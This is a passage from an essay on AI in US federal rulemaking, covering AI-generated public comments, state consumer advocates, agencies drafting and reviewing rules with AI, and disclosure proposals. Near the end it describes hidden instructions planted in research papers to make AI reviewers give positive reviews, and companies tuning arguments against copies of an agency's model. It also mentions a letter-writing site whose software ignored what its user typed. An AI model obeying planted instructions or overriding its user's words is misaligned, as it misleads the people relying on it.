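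*Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that supporters expect AI to help people understand proposed rules and write to agencies, while critics expect it to increase the number of comments without improving them. Public Citizen doesn't want to stop anyone from using AI to write a comment, but it advises campaigners to avoid companies that generate comments with AI until more is known about them. This protects campaigners' reputations, but if they avoid AI altogether, only industry will benefit from cheaper advocacy.

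Citizens also need software that is competent and represents their interests. DoNotPay, a company that sold what it called a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The letter-writing site in the Paramount dispute ignored what its user typed and generated arguments for the campaign's position. A person without expertise may not notice either problem. Trusted charities, unions and libraries could test these tools before recommending them.

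### Advocates who argue for everybody else

Better software doesn't solve the collective action problem, because somebody still has to spend the eight hours checking. Most US states have solved it for electricity and gas customers with a proxy advocate, a body funded or appointed to argue for a widely shared interest. When a utility asks the state regulator for higher prices, the advocate's lawyers and economists argue against the increase on behalf of households.

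This works because of how the office is funded. If two million households each pay $2.50 a year through their bills, the office has $5 million, and no household can leave the cost to others. The office can also save customers more than it costs. If it persuades the regulator to cut a utility's allowed return on $4 billion of shareholders' money by a quarter of a percentage point, customers save $10 million a year. These figures are invented, but their scale is realistic.

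The evidence on consumer advocates is fairly encouraging. In a 2014 study of US electricity regulation, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators were less generous to utilities in states with a consumer advocate. Voters in those states may also watch their bills more closely, so the advocate may not explain the whole difference. Stephen Littlechild (2009) offers more direct evidence of the advocate's role in Florida, where the advocate often negotiates directly with utilities. He found that these settlements accounted for most of the value of electricity price cuts over about 25 years.

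A proxy advocate depends on the legislature that created it. In 2011 Ohio's legislature cut the budget of its consumer advocate by about a third. Companies can also bypass the advocate, however good its analysis is. In 2019 the Ohio legislature approved a bailout of more than $1 billion for two nuclear plants, although the advocate opposed it. Prosecutors later showed that the utility FirstEnergy had secretly paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House.

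A proxy advocate for the public on AI rules would naturally extend this approach. AI could help it analyse many more proposals, and it could learn what people want through short conversations with thousands chosen at random. But households disagree about AI much more than about electricity prices, which nearly all want lower. People would have to decide which positions the advocate takes, and it would need to avoid relying on a model from a company subject to the rules under discussion.

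### Regulators with AI of their own

Agencies that receive more arguments than they can read may also turn to AI. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini, and that a presenter had told more than 100 of its employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from idea to finished draft in 30 days. Salon's reprint of the article, *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), quotes him as saying "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

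Better-equipped regulators should be harder to overwhelm, but they could overwhelm the public instead. Wagner describes companies that flood an agency with paperwork. An agency that produces rules much faster can do the same to small groups, which would then need AI just to keep up. Much also depends on the agency's goals, since faster software won't protect the public from an industry that the agency already agrees with. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using a language model to help rescind half of all federal regulations.

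Some agencies have done less with AI than their announcements suggest. The EPA's list of AI uses had 82 entries, but National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that many were routine, such as scheduling and comparing documents. The EPA classified only one of the systems in use as high-impact.

Other agencies don't reveal which rules AI helped to write, so it is hard to know how far they have gone. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), law professor Bridget Dooling points out that this makes such rules difficult to challenge. Someone who wants to argue that an agency misused AI first has to find out that it used AI. The group Student Defense sued the Department of Education for this reason in October 2025, believing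 that the department had used AI to review and answer public comments, according to Skerry.

### Software on both sides

At a public event, an official at the Transportation Department predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". In rulemaking, a company's software might write a comment, a charity's software might answer it, and the agency's software might summarise both and draft the final rule. Each step saves somebody time, but if everybody uses software this way, no person weighs the arguments.

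US law would not necessarily prevent this. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency hasn't explained it reasonably, and Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, warns that agencies run legal risks if they rely too heavily on AI. But a language model can write a reasonable explanation for almost any decision. Tara Aida, whom Skerry cites, argues that the law treats written answers as evidence that officials considered the comments, which is less convincing now that writing takes little effort. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, expects some agencies to produce better-looking justifications for decisions they would have made anyway.

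Advocates would also learn to write for the software that reads their comments. Nikkei reported a similar practice in science in 2025, after finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as telling them to give only positive reviews. An agency can remove hidden text fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to detect an ordinary-looking argument that a company had tested on thousands of copies of the agency's model and chosen because they always ranked it highly. The company with the most computing power would have an advantage in finding such arguments.

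Agencies may still be right to use software to read comments, since tired staff miss things too and software may be better at finding one new argument among 20,000 similar letters. But even a small error rate matters when a rule attracts many serious comments. If software misses 2% of important points and a rule attracts 50 of them, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An agency could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the discarded comments, but the sample would probably not include the missed point.

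Commenters could more easily spot errors in an agency's AI summary of their comments. The agency could publish the summary before deciding, show each commenter where their argument appears, and give them two weeks to object if it is missing or misstated. A citizen's own AI could check this in seconds. A named official would then have to read the disputed points and answer them personally. The agency would also have to disclose how it had used AI. The Department of Education lawsuit suggests agencies won't always do this voluntarily, so Congress or a court would probably have to require it.
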